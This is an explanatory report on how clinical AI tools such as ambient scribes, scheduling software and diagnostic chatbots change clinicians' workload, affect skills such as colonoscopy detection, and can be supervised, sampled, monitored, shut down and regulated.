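Checking a machine's work takes time even when the clinician finds no errors, so automation can save less work than it seems to. It also changes which tasks clinicians practise. The best-known evidence that this weakens their skills is a Polish study of colonoscopy, but two later studies found no such decline.

### Where the saved time goes

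*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that emergency physicians saved about 73 seconds per patient during the shift but spent 9.1 seconds more per patient on notes after it. Over a shift of 20 patients, that would save 24 minutes at work and add three minutes afterwards.

Some of the saved time goes to extra visits. Rotenstein and colleagues' study of five health systems found a saving of 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or a little over 50 minutes a week for a clinician with 32 scheduled hours. It also found one extra visit every two weeks, which would take about 15 of those minutes a week if a visit lasts 30 minutes. At the rate of 0.8 extra visits a week reported in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, extra visits would take 24 minutes.

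It is unclear how clinicians use the rest of the time saved. Those in Rotenstein and colleagues' study did not clearly work less in the evening. They may have talked longer with patients, taken a break or done other work, but EHR logs don't record any of these.

Clinicians may also overestimate how much time an AI scribe saves them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a survey, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone, though the survey covered everyone and the logs covered only frequent users of the scribe. Symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

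A manager who relies on such impressions could schedule more visits than the saved time covers. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns practices not to use the same saved minutes twice. Someone has to read the scribe's drafts, and a practice that gives all the saved minutes to new patients leaves no time for that.

### Correction work that moves to other people

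Time per note can fall while total work stays the same, because someone else may have to deal with the errors. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that scribe software moves work to later times and to other staff. The software writes the draft after the visit, so the clinician can only check it then. If she misses a problem, someone who was not in the room may have to sort it out.

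A doctor might tell a patient that a scan is worth considering, and an AI scribe might record the scan as planned. A clerk then finds the scan in the note but not in the orders, and has to ask the doctor which is right. Suppose the scribe saves the doctor one minute on every note, but one note in 20 creates ten minutes of this work for other staff. The extra work averages 30 seconds per note, which is half the time saved, but the doctor's EHR log would still show the full minute.

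Preston and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they have not measured how often it does. Staff also follow up on ambiguities in notes that clinicians write themselves. To find out whether scribes add to this work, researchers would have to time the people who use the notes as well as the people who sign them.

### AI Now's report on nurses

Nurses do much of this later work, and they often have little say over the software. Wells and Park (2026) examine nurses' experience in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with Susan, a fictional night nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI before morning and spends part of the night checking AI-written summaries and orders for errors.

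El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June and, in September, a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that opposes much of how hospitals use AI.

Wells and Park built an inventory of the AI tools a nurse may encounter in a day. They started with the tools the focus groups named, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after the workshop. They left out older scores that assign points by fixed rules, so the inventory covers only software that learns from data. They looked closely at three products: Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for watching patients by camera, and Epic's charting tools. None of the nurses in the focus groups had used Oxevision.

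The complaints about Timpani are the most specific. HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, uses it in more than 130 hospitals to plan staffing 30 days ahead. Nurses said it had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and once left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said nobody at his hospital could change the schedule, because a team in Nashville controlled it and staff could reach that team only through the app.

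HCA responded that nursing leaders at each hospital can change or override the schedule, and that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. Both accounts could be true, because managers may have the authority to override a schedule but not use it, or nurses may not know they have it. And if nurses state a million preferences a year, meeting 98% of them still leaves 20,000 unmet.

HCA also objected that 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of the tool's effects. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are, but their findings are good evidence of how such software can fail nurses.

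The interviews can't fully support their broader argument that hospitals are adopting AI haphazardly and almost covertly, with significant risks for workers and patients. They also deny that America lacks nurses, since more than 7 million people hold a nursing licence, and blame thin staffing on cost-cutting. That figure doesn't show how many would take a hospital job, though better staffing might persuade more of them to.

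A survey with no such tie to a union found similar complaints. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research in August 2026:

| Nurses' experience of AI at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt watched or tracked by at least one system | 65% |
| Had new tasks without losing old ones | 63% |
| Spent more time explaining decisions to managers or other staff | 58% |
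| Wrote extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| Spent more time validating or correcting output | 55% |
| Felt safe overriding AI | 38% |

The last figure matters most for supervision, because a hospital may let nurses override software, but most may hesitate to do so if they expect to have to justify themselves afterwards. In a survey described by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of patients' outcomes and needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

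### Nurses who want the tools

Other nurses complain that they have too little AI. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* cites a 2026 report by the publisher Elsevier in which 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians used AI tools for work. Only about half of the nurses said their employer gave them access to such tools, and 53% said AI gave them more choice in how they practise. Many hospital nurses stay at a computer after their shift to enter observations in the record, which Oracle's new product lets them do by voice.

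The consultancy McKinsey also found enthusiasm in *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, where between 63% and 70% of nurses rated each of eight uses of AI "very helpful". But while 63% gave that rating to AI that summarises notes and medical records, 41% were not at all familiar with it, so some nurses must have rated it out of hope rather than experience. McKinsey's later survey of more than 500 nurses, *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, found that nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier, but that the tools had so far left the basics of care largely unchanged.

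These results conflict less than they appear to. A nurse can want software that charts what she tells it, because she stays in charge of the task. She can still resent software that chooses her shifts or flags her for charting late, because she has to follow or explain someone else's decisions.

### What German clinicians expect from agents

Software that acts by itself could shift clinicians' work further from doing tasks to monitoring them. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewers first explained what an AI agent is, then asked how it might affect the participants' work. The participants mostly described what they expected to happen.

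Both professions expected less paperwork, especially in scheduling, documentation and discharge. They also expected to spend time checking the agent's work and handling cases it couldn't, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". One nurse said, "You are never fully 'done' anymore," and worried about finding it hard to stop thinking about work, because an agent keeps running after the shift ends.

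Participants also expected to remain responsible for tasks they no longer did. Physicians talked mainly about who would be held responsible for a bad outcome, while nurses talked more about patients, who would come to them when the software made a mistake. Some participants thought they would gradually lose control over their work, but others saw supervision as a new professional role.

The participants were volunteers, and 25 interviews can't show how many German clinicians share these views. But the interviews suggest that time saved is an incomplete measure of workload, because a clinician responsible for a running agent gives it some attention even when nothing happens, whereas a typed note needs no more attention once it is finished.

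### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Skill loss is easier to study in colonoscopy than in most of medicine because colonoscopy has a standard measure of quality, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer). AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video screen while the doctor searches.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with the software in place, to allow time for the doctors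 to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI.

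The main objection is that the researchers compared two periods rather than randomised groups. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had started with an unusually good three months.

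The results of examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% before the software arrived, although trials of such software usually show a gain of about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only become dependent on AI, they should have done well when it was on. Either the patients had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive both with and without AI.

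Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. That does no harm while the software works, but hospitals would need to keep doctors able to manage without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study "hypothesis-generating".

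### Later tests

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

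| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after the software was gone. This does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill might dip while doctors use AI and recover after they stop.

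*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, is a closer match on that point. It followed one hospital for three years in which half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But this study was not randomised either, and three years of added experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The evidence so far therefore doesn't establish that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills, though a temporary or modest effect remains possible.

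### Trainees who never learn the task unaided

In the Norwegian study, AI clearly helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps, but they did not measurably learn from using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better without AI at the end than at the start. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small lasting gain.

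These doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, but future trainees may have it from the first day. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to look for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel themselves. They propose regular sessions with the AI off and tests of what trainees can do without it.

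The same concern applies to notes. Preston and colleagues point out that writing a note makes a trainee decide what matters, connect the findings and explain the plan. Editing a fluent draft requires less of this, yet a supervisor needs these abilities to notice that a draft has left out something important.

When clinicians never develop a skill, the problem is harder to detect than when they lose one, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. To detect it, researchers would need to train similar groups with and without AI and then test both unaided. Joe-Ann Fergus, who leads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, said in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* that newer clinicians are already losing skills where hospitals use AI to sort patients by urgency. She gave no measurements.

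### How many patients one clinician can supervise

Automation saves the most money when one person supervises many machines or patients. A Nevada nurse told AI Now's researchers that his hospital had replaced the sitters who stayed with patients at risk of falling. One remote worker now watched patients in five facilities, and the nurse did not know how many patients that was in total.

There is little evidence for any particular ratio of patients to clinicians. Kaiser Permanente's study of remote nurses, for instance, tested the system as a whole and did not compare different numbers of patients per nurse.

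The number of patients per remote worker matters because waits for help grow faster than the number of patients. Suppose each patient needs the worker's help once an hour, at random times, for an average of two minutes. With 12 patients, she is busy 40% of the time. With 24, she is busy 80% of the time, so requests often arrive while she is helping someone else. A standard queueing formula puts the average wait at a little over one minute with 12 patients and eight minutes with 24, which is too long for a patient who is climbing out of bed.

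When software renews prescriptions, the number of patients each doctor can cover depends mainly on how often the software escalates requests. At the rate in Utah's first results, 1,000 requests would produce 280 escalations, or about 23 hours of work if each takes a doctor five minutes. Checking a tenth of the other 720 afterwards, at two minutes each, would add less than two and a half hours. A company that wants each doctor to cover more patients therefore has a strong incentive to make the software escalate less.

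### What unions have asked for

According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, many American unions accept AI but want workers to have a say in how employers introduce it. National Nurses United is more hostile, and its president, Cathy Kennedy, traces that hostility to earlier algorithms that hospitals presented as a solution to nursing shortages.

Job automation was among the concerns of the 15,000 New York nurses who went on strike for a new contract in January 2026. Truthdig reports that when 12 of them returned to Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, they had to start using Datavant, a tool that speeds up sending patients' information to insurers. The nurses worked in utilization review, which assesses whether a patient needs care and whether insurance covers it. They expected the tool to help clear the backlog from the strike, but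 in July Montefiore laid off all 12, including Marilyn Shuler, who had worked there for almost 40 years. The hospital denies that it replaced them with Datavant, which it describes as a nonclinical program for paperwork.

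## Designing supervision that catches errors

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not by itself protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions for effective review: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage, from buying the software to retiring it, so that safety does not depend on each person's vigilance.

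### Testing the four conditions

A hospital can write all four conditions into a policy without meeting any of them, so each one needs a test that the hospital could fail. These are examples:

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers what information the software had and which errors it tends to make | Doctors don't know that their scribe cannot record a silent examination |
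| Time | Compare logged review times with the time it takes to read the output and its source | Doctors approve 500-word notes in ten seconds |
| Authority | Count overrides and ask staff what happened after they made them | An override needs a written explanation, but acceptance needs one click |
| Ability to intervene | Ask a clinician on an ordinary shift to stop the software, and time her | She has to email the vendor |

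Logged review times only set an upper limit on how long someone spent reading, since a window can be open while no one reads it. They can still expose impossibly fast reviews, such as the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported at Cigna. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe among pathology experts, though not more frequent. A hospital that only counts wrongly accepted outputs could therefore miss some of the harm caused by rushing.

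Supervisors of agents need a harder version of the knowledge test. Mache and colleagues point out that a supervisor may have to know an agent's current state, the actions it has already taken, its next steps and the conditions under which it will stop. A hospital could pause a job halfway through and ask the supervisor what the agent has changed.

The tests also rely on a specific person being responsible for the review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that hospitals specify who does the review, when they do it, what information and authority they have, and how they record it.

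### Matching supervision to the task

Few hospitals have enough clinicians to check everything closely. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes matching supervision to clinical risk, with audits afterwards for some administrative tasks and stronger checks beforehand for diagnosis and treatment. This is a reasonable starting point, but administrative tasks can also carry clinical risk, as with the document summary that wrongly recorded a healthy London man as diabetic. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for supervision that also depends on whether staff can reverse the software's actions.

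A hospital could instead ask how severe the worst plausible error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how quickly harm would follow. Four tasks might then come out like this:

| Task | Worst plausible error | Can staff undo it? | Time before harm | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a routine check-up | The patient misses the visit | Yes, by rebooking | Weeks | Sampled review |
| Renewing a statin | The patient stays on a drug that is harming her | Partly, by stopping it | Days to months | Escalation under fixed rules, plus sampled review |
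| Answering a message about a swollen leg | The patient stays at home with a blood clot | Not once the clot has moved to her lungs | Hours | Approval before release |
| Adjusting a sedative during surgery | The patient's blood pressure collapses | Usually, if someone acts at once | Minutes or less | Standby takeover, with hard dose limits |

The sedative can do the most immediate harm, but nobody approves each adjustment because the device has to act faster than a person could approve it. That is acceptable only because an anaesthetist is in the room. The message about the leg can wait a few minutes for a physician, but not until the next morning, so the software should also move it to the front of the queue.

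Small changes to a task can change how much supervision it needs. A blood thinner needs closer supervision than a statin, and a caller who moves her check-up because she has chest pain needs a nurse. Hospitals should therefore assign supervision by type of case rather than by product, and the software needs rules for detecting when a case has changed type and escalating it.

### What a sample can show

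Sampled review works only if the sample is large enough to contain the errors that matter. Suppose the software gets a share *p* of cases wrong and reviewers check *n* cases at random. The chance that they see no errors is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

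Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high an error rate could be when a check finds no errors. If n reviews find none, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Utah requires 250 reviews for each group of drugs. After 250 reviews with no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals.

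| Cases reviewed without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if reviewers recognise only a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety. That is encouraging, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care, so the 3% limit does not apply to them.

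A large sample can easily miss rare errors. If software makes an error in 0.1% of cases, 10,000 cases will contain about ten. A 10% sample covers 1,000 cases, and the chance that it includes at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so reviewers would find no errors more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to check about 3,000 cases.

These calculations assume that reviewers choose cases at random, that every case has the same independent chance of error, that the software and the mix of patients don't change, and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The last assumption is the least realistic, since physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught only about a third of the faulty replies to patients. At that rate, the chance of finding an error in the 10% sample falls from 63% to 28%.

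Errors cluster, so hospitals need separate samples for the riskiest groups, much as Utah now counts each group of drugs separately. They also need to write down what counts as an error before reviewing starts, because a change in the standard can look like a change in the software. Fox and colleagues raised the share of suspected errors that an AI reviewer accepted from 9.3% to 79.0% just by making its instructions more lenient.

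### Asking for the clinician's view first

Some interfaces withhold the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded her own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that, for single decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of these measures did not reduce bias when participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

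People may also resent cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the measures that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor with 40 drafts to check could soon learn to type anything that opens the next screen. Requiring doctors to record their own version first also suits diagnosis better than documentation, because a doctor who did this for a visit note would already have written the note the software was meant to draft.

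The software should produce its answer before it receives the clinician's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI often repeated the diagnoses that physicians had entered. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that this influence can make the AI's recommendations more accurate or more harmful.

A less intrusive design shows the AI's advice only when it contradicts the clinician, much like the safety net in the German mammography software. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on a non-medical task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. People kept a correct answer 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, but kept a wrong answer only 41% of the time when correct advice contradicted it. That is the right pattern, though overall performance was no better than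 when everyone saw the advice.

Patients may also prefer the clinician to form a view before consulting the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a medical consultation were averse to diagnostic AI unless the physician had formed an independent view first.

### Linking statements to their sources

An AI scribe can link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording that supports it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Source links make checking a note easier than writing one. A doctor who sees "allergic to aspirin" could click on it and hear that the patient's answer was inaudible.

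Links from the note to the conversation cannot reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could also highlight parts of the conversation that the note does not use. Most of this text would be small talk or details the note was right to leave out, so the software would need to rank it, and a poor ranking could still hide an omitted allergy.

### Planted errors and unedited drafts

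Hospitals can plant errors to measure directly how often reviewers catch them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. Hospitals could use the same method in the background during ordinary work.

Suppose a hospital mixes 30 notes with planted errors into its doctors' queues and the doctors catch 20. Their catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 81%. If the same doctors find 4 genuine errors in a sample of 1,000 notes, the best estimate of the true number is 6. This correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

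Planting errors in current patients' notes to test whether doctors catch them is risky, so the software must block the altered version even if the doctor signs it, and tell her about the error immediately. Old notes would be safer, but the test would measure a different skill because she could no longer compare the notes with her memory of the visit. Frequent test errors may also make doctors more careful than usual, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

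Tracking how many drafts clinicians release unedited takes less effort, but the results are much harder to interpret. In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 21 notes by ear, nose and throat specialists, who changed 34% of the words in the median note, compared with 8% for family doctors. Yet the specialists reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they graded, so they were apparently editing for style.

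A sudden change in how much doctors edit the drafts is more informative than the usual amount of editing. Planting errors in the drafts could then show whether the drafts have improved or the doctors have stopped reading them. Taylor and colleagues are comparing editing figures with physicians' own ratings. Their rating form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so a hospital could repeat the ratings regularly.

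### Physicians who review an AI's interview

Google's g-AMIE, a version of AMIE with extra restrictions, interviews patients without a physician present. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the steps:

1. The chatbot asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to distinguish between them.
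2. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.
3. A third agent writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician later sees the transcript, note and message side by side. She edits them and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with early-career physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the overall quality of the combined result favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, 35.0% of the early-career physicians' cases, and 43.3% of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician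 assistants.

In an indirect comparison with an earlier study, physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full text consultation. The reviewing physicians found the work mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's notes took more time to review than the clinicians' notes because they were much longer.

The physicians' edits during review improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios and made them worse in 13. But the physicians consistently corrected invented details, and they often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. Many of their other edits only shortened the text. The raters may have disagreed with the physicians on points where both views were defensible, so the 13 cases do not prove that review did more harm than good.

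One of g-AMIE's errors shows why the physician needs the transcript. It missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then treated the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The reasoning makes sense to someone who reads only the note. Several physicians also wanted to contact the patient directly, but the interface did not allow it, so they had only part of the ability to intervene that van de Sande and colleagues call for.

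The study is good evidence that an AI can collect and organise a history from actors by text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary care, because the human interviewers were unused to interviewing by text and Google was testing its own product. The later Boston study used real patients but had a physician watch each chat from start to finish. Vedadi and colleagues describe a looser arrangement at Alan, a telehealth company, where a general practitioner must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can take over. Both arrangements protect patients sooner than a later review would, but they save less physician time.

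### AI that checks AI

A second AI system can check every output, which human reviewers often cannot. It is good at judging whether the patient's record supports a statement. Fox and colleagues cite a test on summaries of hospital stays in which the best AI checker, with access to the record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

To test omissions, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. They deleted a fact from one note in 298 pairs, and added or altered something in one note in the other 202. They asked eight versions of an AI checker to judge both notes. The checkers ranked the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would score 50%. The company's own checker also scored close to 50% on omissions.

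Rewording the question and asking it repeatedly did not make the checkers useful. Fox and colleagues think "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look for. They got better results when the software listed the facts established in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. That checker would flag about 37 of them and miss the other 63, and it would also flag about 56 complete notes. A clinician could use it to decide where to look first, but would still need to review the notes it passes. Both improved methods also failed when the deleted fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding remained only in the doctor's summary.

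The checker may also share the first system's errors. If speech recognition turns one drug into another, a checker that reads only the transcript will confirm the wrong drug. Suppose a scribe makes serious errors in 2% of notes and a checker misses a tenth of them. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 0.2% of notes remain wrong. If half of the errors come from a faulty transcript that the checker also relies on, it misses all of those, and 1.1% of notes remain wrong. A checker with the pharmacy record or the original audio would help more than several checkers reading the same transcript.

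Xie and colleagues warn that errors can pass from one agent to the next and that agreement among agents encourages clinicians to defer. Disagreement has drawbacks too. In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a second opinion made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice but more likely to reject correct advice. It made little difference whether they thought the opinion came from another AI or from a person.

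### Updates and drift

Evidence gathered before launch applies only to the version of the software tested. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. They recommend retesting after any material change, with more testing where the risk is higher.

A hospital could keep a fixed set of past cases with agreed answers and run each new version of the software on them before release. It could then return to closer supervision for the first few hundred real cases, because clean reviews of the old version do not show how often the new one makes errors. Both steps require the hospital to know when the version changes. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they audited, so hospitals may need to require one in the contract.

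Performance can also drift without an update, because patients, equipment and the way staff enter data change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model, used across the US Veterans Health Administration, that produced more false alarms over time.

Reviewers who check small samples are slow to detect drift. If software makes errors in 1% of cases and reviewers check 300 a month, they will find three errors on average. But they will find six or more in about 8% of months by chance, so one bad month is weak evidence that the error rate has doubled. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests also tracking missing data, results for different groups of patients, and how often clinicians override the software. These signals are easier to collect, but they show only that something has changed, not what went wrong.

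The hospital or the maker has to do this monitoring, since one clinician sees too few cases to notice a small change. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes law professor W. Nicholson Price II's broader argument that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to catch AI's mistakes.

### Reporting incidents

Error reports should be detailed enough for other hospitals to use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want them to include the software version, the setting, the input and output, what the clinician did, and what happened to the patient. Where possible, the hospital should also record how often it used the software, so that others can calculate an error rate.

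Reports should also include errors that clinicians catch, because these show where the software is failing before it harms someone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, in which only 4% described near misses and 16% described harm. Near misses are probably far more common than the 4% figure suggests, but staff have less reason to report them.

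Hospitals can learn how many harmful AI recommendations clinicians miss by checking which ones reach the final documentation, which a count of injured patients would not show. In a study of Kenyan clinics, reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that there is still little evidence that monitoring and reporting procedures reduce harm to patients, and they present their own proposals as safeguards to test.

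### Stopping the software and working by hand

*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that the people who supervise high-risk systems must have the authority and technical means to deactivate them. Supervisors can use that authority more easily if the hospital has decided in advance what should trigger a shutdown. For prescription renewals, the hospital might suspend automated renewals for a whole group of drugs after one dangerous approval, but respond to a gradual rise in minor errors only by requiring human approval again before renewals in that group are released.

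Stopping an agent can leave work half done. It may have cancelled an appointment without booking the new one, or told a patient to expect a prescription that it never sent. Staff therefore need a list of unfinished jobs as well as an off switch. Stopping the automation is safer in a closed-loop insulin pump, which can fall back to a preset rate.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists the ability to "proceed safely when the system is unavailable" as a condition of meaningful oversight. Meeting that condition requires enough staff as well as skill. At the rates in Utah's first results, software that no longer needed prior approval would handle 720 of every 1,000 renewal requests without escalating them. If the software failed and doctors spent five minutes on each request, those 720 would add 60 hours to the 23 hours they would normally spend on escalated cases.

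A clinic that has reduced its staff to match the software could not quickly absorb the extra work if the software stopped. It would need to identify the patients who will run out of medicine soonest and ask pharmacists to provide emergency supplies where the law allows. Practising for a few hours with the software switched off would show whether staff can still find the information they need and do the task. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for studies of such planned downtime.

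Restarting the agent after an outage also needs a procedure. If a doctor stops a drug during the outage and nobody records the change before the agent restarts, the agent may renew the prescription from the old record.

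## Who answers when a supervised machine causes harm

Even well-designed supervision lets some errors through. American, European and British rules increasingly require a person to review what medical software produces, but they are much less clear about who must compensate a patient when the reviewer misses an error. The clinician who approved the output is usually the easiest to identify, though the hospital, the software's maker or the insurer may have had more power to prevent the error.

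### Human review in American law

Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, partly on the ground that a clinician can check the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
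2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a published guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Whether the FDA enforces device requirements for a program can depend on how soon the event it predicts would happen. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to check the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

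The 2022 version of the guidance required software to offer more than one option. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls this change a significant departure. It also points out that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with just one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004.

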